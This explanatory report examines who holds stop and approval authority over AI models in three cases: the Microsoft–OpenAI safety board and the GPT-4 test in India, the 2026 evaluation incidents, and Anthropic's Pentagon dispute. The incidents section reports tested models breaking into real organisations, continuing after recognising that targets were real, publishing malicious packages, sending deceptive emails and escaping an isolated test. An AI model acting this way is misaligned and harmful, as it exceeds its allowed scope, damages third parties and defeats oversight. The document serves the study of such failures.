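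Staff prepared detailed documents for the board on how the two companies had identified, measured and managed the risks. Where appropriate, these covered evaluations by outsiders and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The board reviewed several models this way, but Microsoft named only GPT-4.

Microsoft alone then carried out a second review, this time of the product built on the model. Bing's chatbot had protections that the bare model lacked, including content filters, standing instructions to the model and a limit on exchanges per session. Microsoft could refer difficult questions to its Responsible AI Council, chaired by the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott.

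Microsoft described no equivalent body above the joint board. It also did not say who sat on the board, how they voted or what happened if the two companies disagreed. It referred to review rather than approval, so it is unclear whether a negative finding would have prevented a release.

The trigger for a review is also vague. Microsoft did not publish the thresholds or explain who judged whether a model had reached one. It also did not say whether a trial on a small share of users counted as a release. A company that thought its trial was too small to count could choose not to refer the model, and the other company might never learn that there had been a model to review.

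### The test in India

The public first heard of the tests in India because Microsoft's new Bing chatbot behaved badly after the company opened it to a limited number of users in February 2023. In a conversation with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, the chatbot called itself Sydney, declared its love for him and wrote that it wanted to escape the search engine. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have encountered the Sydney chatbot months earlier. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* dates tests in India and Indonesia to November 2022.

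Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, made the claim about the safety board public in June 2024. He told the New York Times that some OpenAI employees believed the Indian version of Bing contained GPT-4. According to the article, which the NZ Herald republished, he had been told that Microsoft did not get the board's approval before testing it. He had also been told that the board learned of the tests from a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop a wider release.

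In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. It found that Microsoft had gone ahead with a GPT-4 test in India without clearance, and reported that OpenAI had advised against the test. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the part about India.

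Microsoft's account changed over the same period. The first entry below comes from Semafor's reporting at the time, and the others from Microsoft's summit statement, the NZ Herald and Madhyamam.

| Date | Microsoft's position |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | It had tested a chat feature in India since late 2020, using earlier models |
| October 2023 | The joint review process dated from 2021 and had covered GPT-4 |
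| June 2024 | The Indian tests used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model, and a predecessor of the safety board approved the first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023 |
| April 2026 | It had tested GPT-4 in Bing in India |

The last two positions contradict each other about the model. The first could be accurate but incomplete, since a test that began with older models in 2020 could have switched to GPT-4 in 2022. According to Madhyamam, the reversal came after the New Yorker published its investigation.

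The reference to a "predecessor" is also hard to reconcile with a board whose processes began in 2021. The companies may have just renamed the body. But if the earlier version had a narrower remit, Microsoft could reasonably argue that a limited test had not needed clearance. That defence would be more persuasive if the company's spokesman, Frank Shaw, had offered it in 2024 instead of denying that GPT-4 was involved.

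Both sides now agree that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India and that the companies had some form of joint review, but they have not publicly agreed on whether the review covered such tests. In its reported statements, Microsoft has not claimed that the board approved the Indian test beforehand, which makes the reports that the board did not approve it more credible.

### Who knew, and when

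OpenAI's board of directors, which is separate from the joint safety board, seems to have learned of the test by chance. According to Madhyamam, someone told the director Tasha McCauley about it informally after a board meeting. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had not mentioned it during the meeting. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at the company, recalled the incident as "kind of completely ignored".

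The directors had a related complaint. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, Altman told them in winter 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

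What Altman knew about the India test is less clear. Madhyamam reports both that OpenAI had advised against the test and that its leadership was not told of it at the time. Both could be true if the advice came from more junior staff, or if it was about the chatbot in general and not this test. According to Lokmat Times, the Wall Street Journal had reported in June 2023 that Microsoft released the Bing chatbot despite a warning from OpenAI. If Altman did not know of the test when the directors met, he was not concealing it. But somebody at or close to OpenAI knew enough to tell McCauley, so Altman, as chief executive, could probably have found out.

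Kokotajlo's account was second-hand. Hagey and the New Yorker both relied on insiders, some of whom may be the same people, so the agreement between their accounts is weaker evidence than it looks. The internal documents the New Yorker cited may be stronger evidence.

The sworn evidence about the safety board concerns a different model. Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI who now owns a rival company, sued OpenAI, Altman, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's non-profit mission. The trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk's lawyers used testimony from Toner, the former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the former chief technology officer Mira Murati to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

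In a video deposition, Murati testified that Altman once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass a safety board. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no". Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, calls this board "internal", though it had the same task as the joint board, reviewing models before release.

The jury rejected Musk's claims in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The claims concerned OpenAI's mission and structure, so the verdict does not settle whether Murati or Altman was right about the review. Murati's testimony suggests that OpenAI, like Microsoft, was tempted to bypass a safety board. Each company had its own reasons to release models quickly, and a joint board that gives both members a veto works poorly if neither wants to use it.

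### Why the board could not hold Microsoft back

If Microsoft had referred the Indian test to the board and OpenAI's members had voted against it, Microsoft would still have had everything it needed to go ahead. The Wall Street Journal found, according to Lokmat Times, that a few teams inside Microsoft had access to the model's code and weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs in order to run. Microsoft also owned the servers, ran Bing and had the users.

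OpenAI could have protested, delayed handing over its next model, or sued if the contract required approval. Each step would have come after the test had started and would have antagonised an investor that also supplied OpenAI's computing power. In effect, Microsoft could proceed by default because it had the capability to run the test, even if the joint board had authority on paper.

An approval step binds the company that holds a model only if its access to the model depends on the approval. There are several ways to arrange this:

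- OpenAI could run the model on servers that it controls and let Bing send requests to it, so that OpenAI can refuse them.
- The weights could sit on Microsoft's servers in encrypted form, with the key released only after both companies sign.
- The licence could cover only approved versions, with a fixed penalty for using any other.

The first would have been difficult in 2022, because OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's supercomputers and had few alternatives. Encryption protects a stored copy, but the server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so stopping the server's owner from copying them requires further safeguards. A licence term is the easiest to adopt, but it penalises a breach rather than preventing it.

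Microsoft could fairly have objected to all of them. OpenAI was both its supplier and its competitor, and had launched ChatGPT in November 2022, the same month as the reported tests in India. If OpenAI could block Bing's chatbot on safety grounds, it could also delay a rival product and call the delay a precaution. A deployer that agrees to such a veto needs some assurance that the developer will use it only for safety, such as written criteria, a deadline for decisions or a quick appeal to someone outside both companies.

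OpenAI's charter has a "merge and assist" clause, under which OpenAI would stop competing with another developer that came close to building very advanced AI safely, and would help it instead. According to Tech Brew, notes by Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, record that Microsoft obtained a veto over any such merger when it invested in 2019. If Amodei's account is correct, the companies agreed on a veto that is easier to enforce than one over product tests. A merger needs signatures and takes months, so Microsoft would have time to object, whereas Microsoft could start a test in Bing without OpenAI signing anything.

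Even inside a single company, an approval step fails if staff can publish without it. In April 2024 Microsoft took down WizardLM-2, a language model that its researchers in Beijing had put online without the required safety tests. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* cites an employee who said approval by "the company's Deployment Safety Board" was compulsory before anyone published a model. Microsoft could enforce the rule afterwards because the researchers worked for it, but removing a model from a website does not delete copies people have already downloaded.

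### The expert panel of October 2025

The two companies later agreed to let outsiders settle a different question, whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under the earlier arrangement, OpenAI's board of directors would decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence would not cover it. OpenAI therefore had a financial interest in declaring AGI early, and Microsoft in disputing the declaration.

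On 28 October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any such declaration. This moved the final decision from an interested party to outsiders, though OpenAI still had to make the declaration first. The companies did not specify how the panel's members would be chosen, what test they would apply or when they would have to decide. If the companies had to agree on every member, either could have delayed a verdict by rejecting candidates.

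The verdict would have had mostly commercial effects. OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or 2030, whichever came first. But its licence to the models and products ran to 2032 and now included models developed after AGI, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails" that the announcement did not define.

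The panel could have settled a dispute about money and research rights without either company ruling in its own favour. It did not replace the joint safety board, because it would not have judged whether a model was safe to release and its verdict would not have ended Microsoft's access to a model. A safety panel formed in the same way would also need power over access, or it would have the same weakness as the board.

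The provision lost much of its purpose within months. A joint statement in February 2026 left the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it unchanged. In April the companies amended their agreement so that OpenAI's payments, up to a cap, would continue through 2030 regardless of its technical progress. Microsoft's licence still ran to 2032 but was no longer exclusive. With the payments fixed, the panel had little left to decide, except perhaps when Microsoft's rights to the research methods end. The companies did not announce abolishing the panel, but they do not appear to have appointed anyone to it.

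### Who decides on releases now

At OpenAI, management decides whether to release a model, and a committee of directors can stop it. The company announced this Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. In September 2024 it removed him and made the committee independent under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee was given authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorney general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, obtained a commitment that the committee would stay with the non-profit foundation and could halt a release.

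This gives the committee an authority to stop that the joint board apparently lacked, because OpenAI's management answers to its directors. But the committee still depends on management for information. Directors who learned about the Indian test in a conversation after a meeting could not have halted it, even if the rules had clearly given them the power.

The committee can stop OpenAI from launching a model, but the published terms do not make clear whether it can stop Microsoft from using a version that Microsoft already has under its licence. The undefined "guardrails" or a private contract may cover this.

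Microsoft makes its own decision. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in February 2025, leaves the decision on models that reach its higher risk levels to executive officers or people they appoint. Its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* has a chapter on how the company decides to release models and describes a separate programme for sensitive uses. Microsoft can also apply its own standards to other developers' models. *Microsoft Slows Rollout of Elon Musk's Grok 4 AI Model* (Harikrishnan, 2025) reports that in August 2025 Microsoft offered Grok 4, from Musk's company xAI, only as a limited preview on Azure because of safety concerns. It did not need xAI's consent, because a platform can refuse to host a model without anyone else's cooperation.

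It is unclear whether the joint safety board still operates. Microsoft described it as active in October 2023. The employee quoted six months later attributed a board of the same name to Microsoft alone, which might mean that the joint board had become an internal one, that there were two boards, or only that the employee left OpenAI out. In July 2024 Microsoft gave up another formal link between the companies, its observer's seat on OpenAI's board of directors (Meyer, 2024, *It's for the best that Microsoft and Apple won't be observing OpenAI's board meetings*). Neither company appears to have announced that the joint board has closed, or to have mentioned it in connection with a recent model.

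Microsoft still offers OpenAI's models to its customers, and in September 2026 it added GPT-6 Astra to its Foundry service. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books*, calls Astra OpenAI's most capable model. If no joint body reviewed it, OpenAI decided to supply the model and Microsoft separately decided to host it. Either could have prevented the Foundry launch by refusing. That is a stronger veto than the board provided in 2022, but it ends once Microsoft has the model. OpenAI then depends again on the contract, and on hearing about a new use in time to object.

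## The 2026 testing incidents: four developers, one evaluator and no common procedure

A developer that gives a model to an outside tester also depends on hearing about problems in time. In spring 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google got into the computer systems of real organisations while a firm called Irregular was testing the models' hacking ability. The models were supposed to attack only a simulation, but Irregular's test machines had an open connection to the internet. Anthropic and Irregular did not notice the intrusions until late July.

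### What a developer and its tester decide between them

Developers want to know how well a model can hack before they release it, so that they can add suitable safeguards. In a common test called capture-the-flag, the tester hides secret information on another machine and tells the model to break in and find it. Anthropic wrote in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it uses outside firms because they offer more varied scenarios than it could build alone and because their assessments are independent. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that outside assessors also protect a company against "self-confirmation".

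According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the firm runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, usually within 48 to 72 hours. Developers supply models with some safeguards switched off, because testers learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. Each test therefore instructs a capable model with weakened safeguards to attack something, so safety depends on containing it within the test environment.

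The arrangement divides the decisions between two companies.

| Decision | Who could make it | What happened in Irregular's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the machines can reach the internet | Irregular, which built the environment | The connection was open, while the models' instructions said there was none |
| Whether to lower the safeguards | The developer | Anthropic and OpenAI lowered them to measure underlying ability |
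| What the model may attack | Both, through the scenario and the instructions | Anthropic's prompt set no limits on where to look |
| Who watches the runs | Either | Neither caught the problem as it happened |
| Whether to stop | Irregular, by closing the environment, or the developer, by withdrawing the model | Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July |
| Who tells those harmed | Whoever has the records | Anthropic contacted its three victims, but the OpenAI case is less clear |

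Either company could have prevented the incidents. Irregular could have tested the connection before each run, and Anthropic could have asked for proof that the environment was sealed. Anthropic lists such checks, along with live monitoring by either side, among the measures that would have helped.

### Six runs in 141,006

After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test, Anthropic searched its records for similar cases. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access and found six that had led to break-ins at three organisations.

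Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and a single company. Irregular had invented a target company whose name matched a real website's domain, and the model attacked the real company. It gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of live data, which Anthropic considers the most serious harm it found. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The model then entered that company's infrastructure. In the last run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application.

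The research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. No one at either company halted any of the six runs on the grounds that the target was real. Opus 4.7 also recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, but it carried on. Anthropic says newer models may behave better than older ones, but cautions that three uncontrolled incidents cannot establish this. Two of the three models kept going, so a tester could hardly rely on the model to exercise stop authority.

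Anthropic's usual checks were unlikely to find so few cases. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that, although it monitored some high-risk tests live, it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had reviewed a random tenth of the transcripts, the chance of missing all six would have been 53 percent (0.9 to the sixth power). If it had reviewed a random hundredth, the chance would have been 94 percent. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every bad run it reads.

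Irregular says an incident is difficult to recognise because the logs of a hacking test are full of hacking. Ordinary detection software flags much of what the model is supposed to do, and the incidents usually came hundreds of steps into a run. These are fair reasons why reading transcripts is difficult, but in an environment that should have no internet connection, any traffic to the outside is a warning, whatever the reason for it. Monitoring for that traffic would have been much easier than judging each attack.

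### Who told whom

The dates below come from the posts by Anthropic and OpenAI, with two exceptions. The entries for 7 August come from *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026), and those for Google come from *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Earliest of the Anthropic incidents |
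| May | Google's Gemini model breaks into three companies' systems |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins its review and stops all cyber tests |
| 24 July | Anthropic has identified all three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations, reaching two of the three |
| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI about an incident with its models |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
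| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account |
| Week of 7 August | Meta confirms an incident, and Irregular declines to say whether other clients had one |
| By 18 September | Google confirms its incidents |

Anthropic notified the evaluator, Irregular, of its incidents, while OpenAI learned of its own from Irregular. Constantin reports that the incidents happened in May and that Irregular told the relevant developers in late July. By Anthropic's account, however, the first incidents happened in April and Anthropic was the one that notified Irregular.

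Irregular passed the news to OpenAI two days after Anthropic's message, which is fairly quick, but the public waited much longer. If Google heard in late July, as Constantin's report implies, it took about seven weeks to confirm anything. When Martin asked Irregular on 7 August whether the companies already named were the only ones, a spokesperson said they could not "go into further details".

Irregular had reason to leave announcements to its customers, because a testing firm sees unreleased models and must keep its clients' secrets, and Irregular was still investigating. It writes that it timed its post to follow comments from "all relevant customers". The post is undated but seems to have appeared by mid-August, a month before Google commented. If so, Irregular either did not consider Google a relevant customer at that point or did not wait for all of them to comment.

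Because of the silence, the episodes looked for weeks like separate escapes by several companies' models, and Constantin argues that this misled people. Four developers losing control of four models would be a problem with what the models can do, whereas one badly configured test environment is a problem with how developers manage a supplier.

Anthropic says the organisations that the models had entered had not detected the activity before it contacted them, so the victim of the April incident seems to have gone about three months without knowing. After identifying the incidents, Anthropic took three days, including a weekend, to contact those affected.

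It is harder to tell who notified the owner of the website that OpenAI's model attacked. OpenAI (2026) says that the affected third parties were notified, but not by whom or when. Irregular says it "ensured" that they were told. It also says that models from a few customers targeted the same real domain. The domain's owner could have received several warnings, or none if each company had left the job to another. A contract that named one company to notify the owner would have removed the doubt.

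### Misunderstanding or misconfiguration

The companies agree that the connection should have been closed, but they describe the cause differently. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and calls the open connection a misconfiguration. OpenAI mentions only a misconfiguration. Irregular attributes the choice of company name to "human oversight" and most of the other problems to controls on internet access.

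A misconfiguration is one party's mistake, which that party can fix by checking its settings, but such a check won't fix a misunderstanding, in which two parties had different ideas of what they had agreed. Anthropic told the model in its instructions that there was no internet access, while Irregular writes that controlled access is sometimes essential to a realistic test. Irregular plans a clearer process for agreeing each test's setup with its customers, to prevent "future misunderstandings", which suggests that "misunderstanding", Anthropic's word, is at least partly right. This resembles the untested load tape in Leveson's account of the Milstar satellite, where each group assumed that another had done the checking.

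Irregular and Anthropic also disagree about how many scenarios the problem affected. Irregular traces it to a single evaluation scenario, and its spokesperson told Martin that the cases involved "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". Anthropic describes three different fictional scenarios. Both accounts can be true of the open connection, which may have affected several tests at once. But the coincidence of names explains only the attacks on the real company's website, not the software package or the research model's scan of 9,000 targets.

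Critics found Irregular's description too mild. Irregular had stressed that the incidents involved no sophisticated cyber action, but Martin points out that this fits poorly with the "extensive lengths" to which Anthropic says Mythos 5 went. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping models off the internet during tests was a matter of "basic control measures". Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) also quotes Matt Fredrikson, who runs the rival testing firm Gray Swan and thinks the field probably needs new best practices. Mittelsteadt's view fits this case better, since blocking internet access would have prevented all the incidents. Fredrikson's point applies more to models that can break out of a closed environment.

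Anthropic wrote that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is sensible for one company, and if the tester does the same, both check the connection and the test has two safeguards. But it doesn't settle who has the final say when a tester wants internet access for realism and the developer would rather not allow it.

### When the evaluator opens the connection on purpose

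On 25 July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, began a test in which models had to attack three connected simulated networks. AISI deliberately gave the models live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks that the models could attack and several systems that they could not. The instructions did not cover how the models might use the internet, which AISI considers a possible cause of the 19 events it counted in which models went beyond the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which used outside accounts and services without permission, and the rest involved another developer's models. Anthropic has acknowledged that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in AISI's test. Martin reports that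 the model created fake online personas, sent deceptive emails to real software developers and planted malicious code in a real project.

In this case it was clear who had opened the connection and who was running the test. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the start, and AISI stopped the related tests and isolated the machines within roughly an hour. Irregular's problem had gone unnoticed for months. The comparison slightly favours AISI, because a tester that knows the connection is open has more reason to watch it.

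AISI told OpenAI about the activity on 3 August, six days after detecting it and after the shutdown. A developer needs to know quickly because the same model may be running in another firm's test with the same vague instructions. Clear authority to stop a test does not by itself set a deadline for telling the developer what happened.

### When the victim speaks first

OpenAI's July breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, happened during a test that OpenAI ran itself, without an outside evaluator. The test environment really was isolated, but OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

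Irregular's victims did not know that anyone had entered their systems until Anthropic told them. Hugging Face knew that it had an intruder but not whose it was. The company that could switch the agents off did not know that they were attacking anyone. Hugging Face could defend its own servers and publish a warning, but it had no authority over the test. Its records proved valuable afterwards. According to a commentary in SC Media, Hugging Face recovered roughly 17,600 of the agents' actions, and the attack also affected accounts at four other services.

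Governments also have an interest in prompt notice. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the admissions that followed the Hugging Face breach. The developer has the transcripts, so the owner of such a site depends on the developer for notice unless its own monitoring catches the access. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These incidents may not all have harmed outsiders, but for each one that did, OpenAI would have had to decide whom to tell and how soon.

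### New rules for tests

Irregular disabled the faulty evaluation and, according to a person who spoke to Semafor, cut off internet access for every model it tests until it has a new way of containing them. It also promised a white paper on safe testing and more manual review of what models do.

Anthropic resumed outside cyber tests by the end of August, after asking every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a list of practices:

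- The environment has no internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation.
- The tester confirms that the exercise can be solved, because models that face an impossible task tend to look for other ways in.
- The prompt states what the model may and may not do, as instructions and not as claims about the environment.
- A monitor that knows the permitted scope watches each run, ends it if the model goes outside, and alerts a person.

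If a tester needs internet access, Anthropic will work with it to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope. This condition addresses the disagreement over realism, but Anthropic does not specify who decides whether it has been met. The third practice responds to the Irregular cases. The statement "You do not have internet access" was false, and it gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the game. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left the connection open.

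The monitor is software with the authority to stop a test, so stopping no longer depends on a person reading a transcript in time. The published list does not assign the power to restart, which American offshore rules give to one named person. It also sets no deadline for telling the developer, the victims or other developers whose models were tested in the same environment.

OpenAI promised on 4 August to review its approach to outside testing, including stop conditions, requests for internet access, and how to make notification and escalation clearer. It also said it would bring together national AI institutes, evaluators and other developers to work on shared practices. Both companies were writing rules for their own tests. No organisation had the kind of authority over all four developers that a reliability coordinator has over American electricity companies, so none could order them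 all to search their records at once.

The SC Media commentary proposes closing part of this gap by contract. Most incident clauses cover a single engagement, so a tester has to warn a customer only about harm connected with that customer's own test. Under the proposal, a tester that found a serious defect in a shared environment would have to notify every customer whose runs had used that environment, even if it found the defect during another customer's test. Customers could also ask the tester to check their past runs against the faulty configuration.

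For that to work, the tester has to keep a dated record of each run, including the version of the environment, its network settings and the state of the model's safeguards. The proposal would suit a case like Irregular's well, because it would have given OpenAI a right to the warning it received on 29 July, and a smaller customer the same right. But the tester would owe this duty only to its customers. A company whose website a model has broken into has no contract with the tester, so its right to a warning would have to come from a law or a public promise by the developer.

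### The evaluators inside OpenAI

On 12 September Sam Altman of OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge to let independent evaluators work inside the company, promising them "employee-like access". Ten days later OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that these include time for the company to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. On 16 November OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers work with four organisations.

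Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest terms. Transluce, a non-profit research group, will spend six weeks from early December examining OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access and can ask for redactions of confidential information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It takes no payment, keeps editorial control of its report, and can reveal which requests OpenAI refused and whether the redactions affected its conclusions.

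Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. The terms, as quoted by the blog thezvi, forbid OpenAI from demanding a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of its work as essential to the agreement.

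METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within the limits of its agreed access. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

Many researchers thought this fell well short of Altman's promise, and Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that assessors could not read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to staff. OpenAI answers in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that assessors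 can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the company for having the final say over much of the investigation. The blog thezvi adds that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

Anthropic's arrangement raises a different doubt, about the evaluator's independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses.

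### Who can halt a run

An evaluator that controls the machines can halt a run. The known terms for the evaluators inside OpenAI provide for access, reports and complaints, but do not include a power to stop OpenAI from training or using a model.

| Evaluator | Power to halt | What else it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Yes, in its own environment | Warn its customers and publish |
| AISI | Yes, on its own test networks | Warn developers and publish |
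| Transluce | None among its listed terms | Publish with redactions, and go to OpenAI's safety committee |
| Apollo Research | None in the reported terms | Publish two reports and explain what limited them |
| METR | None in the reported terms | Choose what to investigate within the agreed training run |
| Goodfire | None in the reported terms | Report to OpenAI's researchers and publish some findings |

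Even the right to publish may be weak. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) said that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information. OpenAI did not do so, but METR told readers not to treat the work as "robust formal oversight". Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that in April AISI could not test the final version of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The public had to take OpenAI's word that they worked.

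Transluce has the most promising route to getting a release stopped. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors that can halt a release, or it can raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. This partly fixes the weakness in the Microsoft case, where the directors learned of the test in India by chance. But the route is slow, and the Hugging Face attack was over in about three days. The committee's known power also covers releases, whereas OpenAI's agents did the damage during an internal test.

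OpenAI could let an embedded evaluator pause a training run or an internal test, with one named OpenAI executive deciding when to resume. A mistaken pause would waste computing time and might delay a product, and an evaluator that does not bear those losses could be too quick to order one. A short time limit on each pause would contain the losses. The larger problem is that an evaluator can only stop what it sees. Transluce will mostly read transcripts of past runs, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on the approved list. Neither would be likely to learn of an attack in progress unless OpenAI also gave them a live view of its monitoring.

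## Anthropic and the US Defense Department: who decides how a model may be used

Once a developer has tested a model and sold it, the customer may want to use it in ways the developer considers unsafe or wrong. In early 2026 Anthropic insisted that the US military not use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for anything lawful. When Anthropic refused, the department designated it a "supply chain risk" and began removing Claude from its systems. Anthropic challenged the designation under two laws, and won in one federal court and lost in another.

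### From negotiation to designation

The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The department began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, in March 2025, and in July it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the usage policy for this work allowed uses including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The policy had always prohibited the two disputed uses, but the department had still given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

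In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded drafts with Under Secretary Emil Michael from December. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

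Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the department's other vendors would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

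The dates below come from Lin's order, except those for the appeals court in Washington. Most of the appeals court dates come from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the last comes from Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announces the designation |
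| 3 March | Hegseth signs the formal designation, relying on two separate laws |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and petitions the appeals court in Washington |
| 26 March | Lin blocks the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under one law |
| 8 April | The appeals court refuses to suspend the designation under the other law |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
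| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the other designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks for a rehearing by the full appeals court |
| 18 November | The government opposes a rehearing |

### The case for the department

Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law on surveillance or weapons, but nobody elects the people who write a company's usage policy. If a supplier can rule out lawful operations, it takes part in decisions about force that belong to the government. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

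In a court declaration, Michael gave the example of a meeting on 4 December 2025 at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. The call would have made the policy more flexible, but it would also have added an approval step in the middle of an operation. The person answering the call could not have seen what Claude was being asked to do, and if nobody answered, the default would have been to refuse.

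Even a fixed limit needs someone to interpret it. Suppose an intelligence officer wants Claude to search the call records of 10,000 people who phoned a foreign number. The officer's lawyers might consider this a lawful, targeted search, while Anthropic might consider it mass surveillance. A senior official can settle such a question within the department, but Anthropic, as an outside company, doesn't have to accept the answer.

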